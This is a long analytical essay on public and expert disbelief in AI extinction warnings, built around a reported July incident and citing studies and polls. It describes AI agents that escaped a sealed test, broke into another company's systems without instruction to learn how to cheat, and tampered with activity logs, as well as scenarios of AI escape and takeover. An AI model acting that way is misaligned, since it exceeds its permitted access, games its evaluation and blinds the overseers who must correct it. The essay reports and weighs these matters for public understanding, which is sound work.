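The most reassuring reading of the July incident is that people dealt with it. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and improved its alarms, and its staff used a Chinese AI model to help fight off the agents. In *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan*, Gold expects a future breakout to do lasting damage, perhaps at a hospital, but to be "quickly stopped, at least for now".

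This reading is right about July, but containing one attack is little evidence of how often people will have to contain another. If people contained 99% of serious escapes, the chance of containing 100 in a row would be about 37%. An uncontained escape would not necessarily be a catastrophe, so this is not an estimate of the risk of extinction. The containment rate might also fall as the agents become more capable.

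The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a five-level severity scale for losing control of AI. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse what has happened, and by that test the July attack was no worse than Level 3. But at Level 4 an AI may also hide what it is doing and cause real harm, and July's agents had some success in tampering with the logs of their activity, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Someone who knows only that people contained the attack would miss this similarity to Level 4.

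### "It was careless testing"

Others blame the people who ran the test. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack. It quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks talk of rogue agents that scheme and escape from cages is a misleading metaphor, and blames the humans who failed to make the test safe. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that very basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of machines with their own intentions helps the company avoid responsibility. Anthropic also blamed human error for similar break-ins by its models, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

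If people are to blame for the incident, the remedy is competent engineering, and the incident is weaker evidence that AI systems are hard to control. But the agents' behaviour still matters. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open is responsible for what happens next, but the danger depends on whether the cage held a rabbit or a tiger. Platformer makes a similar point, that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

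The disagreement is about whether companies will be careful enough in future. Khlaaf thinks they could easily have done better. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) has a gloomier term in its title. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" to mean one that a complicated system will eventually produce even if nobody is unusually careless. If safety does depend on companies never being careless, what happened in July is a reason to worry.

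### The steps that the incident leaves out

As an illustration, this is how someone who holds this view might tell a stranger about the incident:

> In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be sealed off from each other and from the internet. The agents found a way to talk to each other, and hundreds of them broke into another company's computers to work out how to cheat. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Companies are now building much more powerful agents, and next time we might not be able to stop them.

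This version is more believable than the one about chess because everything except the last sentence reports what happened. But the last sentence contains the whole forecast, and a stranger could reasonably ask, "Stop them from doing what?" The story shows that agents can break rules to get what they are after and that their makers can fail to notice. It gives no reason to think that the agents could gain physical power or that people could never recover.

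A bigger incident would only partly solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people cannot predict the damage a stronger system would do by scaling up the damage done by weaker ones. Any incident that people recover from also leaves out the step in which recovery becomes impossible.

It is also unclear which future problems the August participants had come to believe in. Two of the three problems on Engagious's list involve people misusing AI, and the Hugging Face incident is poor evidence for either, because no person ordered the attack. Participants may just have become more alarmed about AI in general.

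They may also have taken the missing steps from films. After hearing about Hugging Face, they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which machines turn on people. Engagious thinks that acknowledging that the subject sounds like science fiction gave them a familiar reference point. This is some evidence against the worry that such films make people dismiss the danger. However, someone who gets the later steps from *Terminator* will expect an army of robots that hates humanity.

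The AI safety worker who was so shaken by July did not have this problem, because they had read for years about how an escape could lead to extinction. The incident made the first step believable, and they already knew the rest of the argument. Elmore describes her reaction to ChatGPT similarly, as the first domino falling in a long row she had spent much of her life setting up. She would therefore teach the public a general view of AI risk before the next incident, rather than particular scenarios that people could mistake for predictions. She accepts, though, that a scenario can help people see how a loss of control could happen at all.

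## The view that the path is hard to explain because it has not been shown

Trippenbach, Yudkowsky and Elmore disagree about how to explain the danger, but they all believe that AI systems could one day kill everyone. In the sceptics' view, Coxon could not describe the path from a hack to extinction simply because nobody has found one, so a listener who sees a gap there is right.

### The RAND study

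*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, describes one of the most serious attempts to find a path to extinction. Vermeer led the study at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

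They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out in detail how an AI might do it. They ignored the question of whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. The collapse of civilisation did not count, because they were looking for the death of every human being. They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
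- **Pathogens.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected.
- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately changing the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. An AI would need to have much stronger greenhouse gases made on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

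Killing everyone is surprisingly hard. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a pathogen that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,300.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists four things that Vermeer says an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The last requirement is easy to forget, but without it the AI would stop working before it had killed all the survivors.

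The team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but they could not rule it out. This conclusion is weaker than their original hypothesis, and it is more credible than a guess because they reached it by looking for ways they might be wrong. Vermeer wants stronger safety measures but does not want to stop AI research.

The study is strongest on the final step from a hack to a catastrophe, which is the weakest part of most warnings. But it left out disempowerment. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, replied that an AI which had taken control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides, and take as long as it liked to find the rest. On this account, the 8,300 survivors would not be left to rebuild in peace.

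This reply is reasonable, but it answers a different question from RAND's. RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone by particular means, whereas the Observatory assumes that the AI already rules the world and asks what it could do next. The Observatory doesn't explain how the AI came to rule the world, which is what Coxon's listeners wanted to know.

### Claims that nothing could disprove

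Heidy Khlaaf argues more generally that claims should be ones people can disprove. She told CNN that science requires this "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The same story, carried by Scripps News, compares the claim about extinction with Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX will put people on Mars within five to seven years. People can test Musk's claim by asking whether SpaceX has a working vehicle, a lander or a base on Mars, and it has none of them. It is much less clear what to ask someone who says that a superintelligence will kill everyone.

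Khlaaf objects to answers like Soares's reply that a self-improving AI would think of methods no human could imagine. If humans can't imagine the method, no fact about laboratories or missile silos can show that it would fail.

Khlaaf made the stronger argument about nuclear weapons, where she was specific. To show how hard it is to reach systems that are cut off from the internet, she noted that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. The example also shows that software can reach such systems if a person carries it in, but damaging equipment is very different from launching missiles. Soares didn't defend the nuclear route and turned instead to an AI that develops its own weapons, a scenario for which neither of them has any data.

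Larsen's scenarios are easier to test than Soares's answer because they include specific events and rough dates. But when CNN asked him whether he had any doubts that the current path leads to superintelligence, he said it would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If governments passed some moderate safety laws in 2027 and no superintelligence had appeared by 2035, Larsen and a sceptic could still disagree about whether the laws had prevented it or it was never going to happen.

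The percentages have a similar problem. If Hubinger's figure is only slightly above 10%, he gives people an almost 90% chance of surviving the decade, so their survival to 2036 wouldn't show that he was wrong. A weather forecaster who says "10%" every day can soon be checked against many days of weather, but this forecast covers a single decade. Vermeer therefore rejects such figures as quantitative forecasts by qualified people. He told the Los Angeles Times that they are "better understood as prophecies", and that they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

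He is right about the numbers, but "prophecy" is too strong a word for all of the reasoning behind them. Soares also told CNN that if escaped AIs did not care about people and had any goal that more computers would help with, they would by default turn the world into something that people could not survive. Researchers can test premises of this argument, such as whether AI systems acquire resources nobody asked them to, and whether training stops them from doing so. The argument is weakest in taking for granted that the AIs have "escaped", which is much of what Soares needs to show.

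Demanding a test of the whole claim at once would also be unfair. Nobody has tested what 12,000 warheads would do to the climate, yet RAND's verdict on nuclear war depends on an estimate of that effect. People can take the estimate seriously because scientists have separately studied how smoke blocks sunlight and how crops respond to cold. Khlaaf could fairly demand similar evidence for each step, but for AI that evidence exists only for the first few.

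### From computers to biology

Eric Xing asks for nearly the same thing. He told CNN that handwaving about superintelligence is fine in a casual conversation or a debate, but that laws need a "chain of physical evidence" with consequences people can measure.

He thinks the missing step is getting from a virus's design to the virus itself. A design is information, which a computer is good at producing, but his Lego comparison was about the physical work of making the virus. If a good design were enough, he says, "drug design would be very easy".

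Larsen finds it easy to imagine an AI tricking somebody into doing that work, because people already ask AI systems which experiments to run. This is a good answer to the question of who would do the work, but it does not address Xing's other point, that the work usually fails even when skilled people are trying to make it succeed. An AI that had deceived a laboratory worker would still need the biology to work, probably after many attempts, without anyone, including the worker, noticing what the attempts were for.

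Soares suggested that an AI could replace the worker with an automated laboratory or with the robots that Musk hopes to build. Once robots can make factories and energy infrastructure as well as more robots, he said, people might "silently cross the point of no return" and find that they could no longer turn the machines off. This is a mechanism that people could watch for. So far, no robots are building one another in large numbers, and Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, his humanoid robot. That is evidence about how soon robots could reach this point, but it doesn't tell us whether they could eventually reach it.

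The sceptics also partly disagree with each other. Xing thinks the biological route would probably fail, while RAND considered it the most plausible of the three. But RAND's version relied on people to carry out the attack, as the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times notes. So a person who wanted to cause extinction might find AI useful. Neither Soares nor Larsen has shown that an AI could cause extinction without such a person, and Xing has not shown that it couldn't.

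### Human words for machines

Melanie Mitchell objects to talk of agents that scheme and escape. Her wider complaint is that AI researchers have always borrowed terms such as "thinking", "reasoning" and "understanding" from human life and "glibly applied" them to very different processes in a computer. This worry goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and found that people thought it had emotions even when they knew it was a machine.

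July's attack illustrates her point because it can be described in two ways. One could say that the agents wanted to know how the test worked and plotted to find out. One could also say that training had made some programs likely to produce whatever raised their score, and that their output included commands for breaking into Hugging Face. A listener who hears that the agents "wanted" and "plotted" may suppose that they also want freedom or revenge, although nothing that happened in July suggests it.

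The second description makes it harder to assume the later steps without arguing for them. Anyone who says that a future system will resist being switched off has to explain why its training would make that behaviour likely. Carlsmith's explanation, that a system cannot finish its task once it is off, does not depend on the system having feelings. Mitchell's criticism therefore removes a bad reason for believing the warning but does not affect this better one. The human words are also useful shorthand, since it is often easiest to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it wants to save its queen.

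A sceptic who took her advice might tell a stranger about the incident like this (the wording is an illustration):

> In July, OpenAI switched off some safeguards, put about 1,200 AI agents in a badly sealed test and failed to watch them. Hundreds of them broke into another company's computers. OpenAI should be held accountable for that, and regulators should make sure it does better. You may also hear that later systems will kill everyone. Nobody has shown how a program would get from hacking to killing everyone, so it is worth asking for each step and the evidence behind it.

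This view gives the stranger a good question to ask and claims very little that anyone could dispute. But the stranger could easily take "nobody has shown how it would happen" to mean "it won't happen". A doctor who cannot find the cause of a pain has not shown that the patient is well. The view also leaves out the strangest fact about July, that nobody told the agents to attack anything.

### People as the real danger

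Many sceptics do expect people to use AI to kill other people. The Los Angeles Times column that quotes Vermeer says that everything AI does comes down to human activity at some level. It gives an example from the start of the Iran war, when the US military relied on AI to identify a target and bombed a primary school, killing as many as 180 people. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, similarly expects the worst harm to come from people who train AI systems for destructive purposes and release them.

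Grace Huckins, who reports on AI for MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. According to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, she asks what the cult would have done with a tool that could design a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. A listener can find this example frightening without any theory of machine goals.

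But the fact that people are dangerous does not show that AI systems are safe. In July, OpenAI did not find out what its agents had done until a week after the attack was over. This is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times column's claim that the systems people blame for running wild are still under their handlers' control.

Franzen has two further reasons for thinking that AI won't exterminate people by itself. He believes that people could fight back with other AIs of similar power, which is plausible. He also believes that any AI powerful enough to exterminate people would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This prediction about a superintelligence is untested, so anyone who rejects Soares's predictions for being untested should be just as wary of it.

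### Two journalists who disagree

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review held a subscriber event on whether AI would really kill everyone. Two of its journalists, Huckins and senior editor Will Douglas Heaven, later answered readers' questions in writing, and their answers appear in MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026). They disagree about extinction, but both expect AI to contribute to some deaths. Huckins mentions drones that have already killed people in Ukraine, and Heaven could imagine a swarm of agents attacking critical infrastructure.

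Heaven thinks that AI could kill everyone only in apocalyptic fiction, and that such stories have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is going. He allows that people who want to prepare for the worst may have a point, but he worries that the hype could lead people to play down more urgent problems with today's AI and the companies that make it.

Huckins calls extinction unlikely but does not dismiss it. She notes that the people who predict doom have been disturbingly accurate in recent years about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to align. She adds that this does not mean their darker predictions will also come true.

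Her argument is stronger than it may look, because it supplies some of the testing that Khlaaf asked for. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, but people can check the smaller forecasts that came with it. If someone predicted years ago that AI systems would cheat on tests and evade their monitors, and the systems now do, that person deserves more attention than before. But all the successful predictions concern the early part of the path. Someone who got that part right has shown some skill, but may still be wrong about extinction. Heaven also relies on a forecast when he says where the technology is going.

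### The charge that it is marketing

Some sceptics go further and say that the warnings serve the companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are science fiction and that laboratories find them tempting because they help with recruiting. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that awe attracts funding, and calls superintelligence an "accountability sink" because discussing what a future AI might decide draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* points out that most of the insiders who predict doom go on building the technology, and suggests that they want the public to debate only how to build it, not whether to.

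The companies do have something to sell. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warns of "existential risks to humanity". The same document reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion last year on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The column suggests that the warning might be "doom-bragging" (boasting about the product's power) or a way to distract investors from the losses. It also offers a more ordinary explanation, which seems more likely to me. Amodei had already talked about such risks in public, so it would have looked odd to leave them out of a document meant to tell investors what could go wrong.

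There is a good deal of evidence against marketing as a general explanation for the warnings. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, which could cost the companies revenue and hurt their share offerings. It calls the warnings "a massive failure" if they were marketing. Soares and Yudkowsky say in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that Soares has worked on the problem since 2013 and Yudkowsky since 2001, long before there was a chatbot to advertise, and Coxon resigned. None of these people is free of other motives, since whistleblowers can get book deals and The Contrarian notes that Yudkowsky's institute has taken money from Silicon Valley, but it is hard to believe that they are insincere.

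A speaker with a bad motive may still be right. A locksmith who warns about burglars hopes to sell locks, but burglars do exist. If others can check an argument, it doesn't matter much who pays the person making it.

The September audience did not get such an argument. It heard that people who build AI were frightened, and had to decide whether to trust them. When a warning relies on the speaker's authority, it is fair to question the speaker's interests. Some of the suspicion therefore comes from the steps missing from the argument, and companies could reduce it by giving reasons instead of percentages.

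Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related complaint, that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender objects there to how the news decides who counts as an expert. Her case is strong on extinction, because much of the path lies outside computer science. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, told CNN that "precious few" people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. A researcher at Anthropic who knows better than almost anyone how agents behave in training may know no more than the reader about how a pathogen spreads.

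The charge of distraction is separate, because a sincere warning could still draw attention away from job losses or data centres. Researchers can test this charge by experiment, because it is a claim about how audiences react.

### What Field's survey of experts found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the people who knew the argument best were the most impressed by it, the opposite of what one might expect if the path were missing. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

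One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the tendency behind Carlsmith's argument about power. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it less were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Another idea was scalable oversight, ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it, 15% thought one could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

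Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they have not come across the research, not because they reject it. If so, the difficulty of explaining the danger starts inside the profession. But the evidence is thin. The 15% represents three or four people, and the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

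A small group of respondents could also have produced most of the correlation. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field belonged to, and they were far more worried than the others. If they averaged 3.5 on his familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1, the difference between the two groups would give a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowing the idea made no difference within either group.

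The survey also does not show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people read about it. Field had each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. This did not clearly change their opinions, although one short passage is a weak test. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

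Most importantly, familiarity with an argument is poor evidence that it is sound. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology. Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but it would be just as hasty to conclude that they fear AI because they do not understand it. The survey did not cover virology, nuclear command systems or robotics, where the disputed steps of the argument lie.

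## How many people believe the warning, and what they think would cause the harm

The four views disagree about what stops a listener from following the path from a hack to extinction. In polls, most Americans now accept the warning in some form, although Trippenbach and colleagues expect most listeners to reject it. These Americans may have been persuaded by a different argument, or may have accepted the warning without following the argument from hacking to extinction.

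### The polls of September 2026

Politico's poll began five days after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and those who voted for Kamala Harris were equally likely to call it almost certain, at 17% each, but that 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

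Few respondents can have estimated a probability. For many of them, "almost certain" may simply have been the strongest available way to say that AI frightens them. Taken literally, the answers would make one American in six far more pessimistic than Hinton, who puts the chance at 10% to 20%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked a national sample of adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

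The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online over four days ending on 20 September. The poll also produced a figure of 73%, but this was the share who were worried that AI companies are doing too little to stop the technology from seriously harming society. Someone worried about fraud or unemployment could agree with that without ever having thought about extinction.

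CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, covered AI that acts on its own, which is closer to what happened in July. Most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own and harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Later polls, in the US and elsewhere

A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post covered both ends of the path from a hack to extinction. Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling, and asked them to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

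- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- AI eliminating many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- AI increasing economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

So at least 40% of Americans saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction, though many of them may still have considered extinction possible. The 62% figure concerns a risk close to the gradual route, in which people come to depend on AI systems until they can no longer do without them. Nearly twice as many people rated this risk high as rated the risk of extinction high. However, a person can lose the habit of deciding things alone while society keeps control of its AI systems.

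In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). People can want a safeguard without expecting a disaster, just as they buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire.

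Belief in the danger is also common outside the US. The German industry association Bitkom reported in November that 49% of 1,006 people aged 16 or over feared that an AI acting independently could wipe out humanity, according to etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026). But 56% saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. In Russia, the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could escape human control as it develops were "rather justified or rather exaggerated". Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 59% called them justified and 31% exaggerated.

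Older people were more afraid in both countries. In Germany, 61% of those aged 65 or over feared extinction, compared with 34% of those under 30. But in American data from 2023, belief in extinction fell with age, so neither the young nor the old consistently take the warning more seriously.

### Why the figures differ

People can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, pointed out that people answering a question about concern may be saying how probable the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Somebody who gives extinction a 1% chance could sensibly be "very concerned" about it. Quinnipiac also set a low bar by describing AI only as something that "could potentially" threaten survival.

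A time limit matters even more. In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave no time limit, 44% of Americans said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 22% thought this at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and only 9% in the next 10 years. Hubinger's figure also covers 10 years.

Other polls fall in between. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, in which 27% considered extinction from AI likely. Only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

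| What people said about AI and extinction | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely | Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| A significant risk or almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 37% |
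| A high risk | ABC News and Washington Post, October 2026 | 33% |
| Likely | Jain, June 2026 | 27% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |

A journalist could use this table to write either that three-quarters of Americans fear for humanity's survival or that fewer than one in ten expect AI to end humanity soon. The two Politico rows come from the same answers and differ only in whether they include people who said "moderate".

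People's answers also depend on what they compare AI with. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. And 72% said in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

When the same organisation asked Americans in another 2023 survey for the probability that AI would cause extinction, the median answer was 15%, and 13% of people said zero. That median was within Hinton's range three years before Coxon's thread, though almost none of the respondents can have known the reasons Hinton would give.

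### Whether the warnings of September changed opinion

The September polls took place during intense news coverage. In the Reuters and Ipsos survey, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But answers to questions that pollsters had also asked earlier hardly changed, so the coverage may not explain the high figures. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times reports that the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39%, which could easily be sampling error.

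Neither of those questions mentions extinction, so belief in extinction may have risen while the general mood stayed the same. To find out, a pollster would have to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September. The polls in the table can't show whether belief rose, because they differ in wording and answer options as well as date.

The rise is clearer over several years. Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans in 2015 and 55% in early 2023 were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a similar question. The share of people who told YouGov that such an outcome was likely also rose, from 44% in 2023 to 53% in October 2025, months before the Hugging Face attack became known.

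General unease about AI has grown more slowly recently. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Gallup, however, found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. So the public was already uneasy when the warnings came in September, and a majority had been telling pollsters for some time that AI might destroy humanity.

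### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

Quinnipiac was unusual in asking about the cause. It asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, at least 40% must have had that concern without considering AI agents the bigger worry. They agree with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but many of them may be imagining a terrorist or a dictator using it. People who imagine this can believe the warning without most of the steps in the argument about loss of control. They might also support the wrong remedy. Keeping powerful AI from criminals would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI was running the agents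 itself.

The question has weaknesses. Respondents who feared both had to pick one. The question was also about "harm to humanity", which covers much more than extinction. And someone who blamed OpenAI for July's attack could reasonably have chosen "humans", even though the agents acted without permission. The 52% therefore includes some people who share Coxon's worry but blame the companies.

Other polls show the same preference. In the Bitkom survey, 80% of Germans saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, while 49% feared that an independent AI could wipe humanity out. Part of this gap must come from the outcomes described rather than the causes, since a danger to humanity can be much less severe than extinction. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments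 would use AI to attack the US within 20 years.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked an open-ended question, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?", and grouped each person by the concern they expressed most strongly. The largest group, 21%, worried mainly about mistakes and misinformation. Another 14% worried about malicious use by bad actors, 8% about deepfakes and impersonation, and 8% about AI becoming autonomous, which the pollster labelled the "Terminator scenario".

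People in the Civiqs survey brought up human misuse almost three times as often as autonomous AI, if deepfakes count as misuse. In Quinnipiac's survey, which named both dangers, the ratio was about 1.6 to one. The interviewer's mention of autonomous agents probably made some people think of a danger they would not have raised themselves, but the July attack, which came between the two polls, may also have affected the answers. Civiqs put another 12% of its answers under "lack of control and regulation", and the examples it gives are complaints about careless companies and absent regulators rather than about losing control of AI.

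People may have this preference because they don't think of AI as something that acts. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that Americans largely see generative AI as having limited agency, but its evidence only weakly supports this. Only 29% thought that such systems could operate in the public's best interest, and only 25% thought that they were transparent about how they produce their output. Someone could doubt these things because they think AI is a passive tool, or because they think it is dangerously independent.

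Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted in October by the publication Cybernews. Most of them also saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Still, about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

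### Trust in the people who give the warning

A listener who cannot follow the argument has to decide whether to trust the person making it. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had little, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll believed AI leaders are sincere when they say the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. A person can distrust a company's leaders and still believe their warning, as Coxon did.

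Distrust of AI companies may help explain why so many people expect humans to cause the harm, since they may think the companies themselves could misuse AI. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also credited the companies with trying to advance science and medicine. One respondent in the Civiqs survey was not scared of AI but wrote that "capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me".

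CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes scepticism about official policy across age groups and education levels. People may trust independent scientists more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, lists university researchers and international bodies among the sources people trusted on AI safety, although one person in five trusted nobody.

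### Why some people disagreed in 2023

The best evidence about why people reject the warning is more than three years old. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that many leading AI researchers signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

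People can agree with the statement without expecting extinction, because even a small risk of it could still deserve priority. To learn why people disagreed, the researchers showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. They sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason. The last column of the table matches each reason to a step on the path from a hack to a catastrophe.

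| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Step it disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems are more important | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The harm becomes global and permanent |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The tendency persists in more capable systems |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | An agent breaks a rule, or people fail to stop it |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | None |
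| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Systems gain resources and resist correction |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | No particular step |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | Power over computers becomes physical power |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other dangers, such as climate change or nuclear war, are more urgent. The statement's wording invited that comparison, and someone can hold this view while accepting every step of the argument that AI might kill everyone. About 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, said outright that AI would not cause extinction, and many of them gave no argument for it.

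People who said that AI was not a threat yet were, in a sense, agreeing with Coxon about present systems, but they did not share his forecast. Many seemed to think that if AI could not cause extinction today, nobody needed to worry about it today. That would be true only if people were certain to have enough time to respond to the danger.

July's attack is most relevant to the objection about control. Some people who raised that objection thought an AI could do only what a human had programmed or told it to do, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Others thought people could and would regulate AI, a prediction about governments that is still unresolved.

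Only two of the 342 mentioned that AI has no body, yet Xing and other expert sceptics object most strongly to the step from computers to the physical world, which is also the step with the least detail in the warnings. Ordinary doubters may reject an earlier step, or they may never have considered the steps because the statement did not include any. Only about ten people complained about science fiction, which is evidence against films being a major reason for disbelief.

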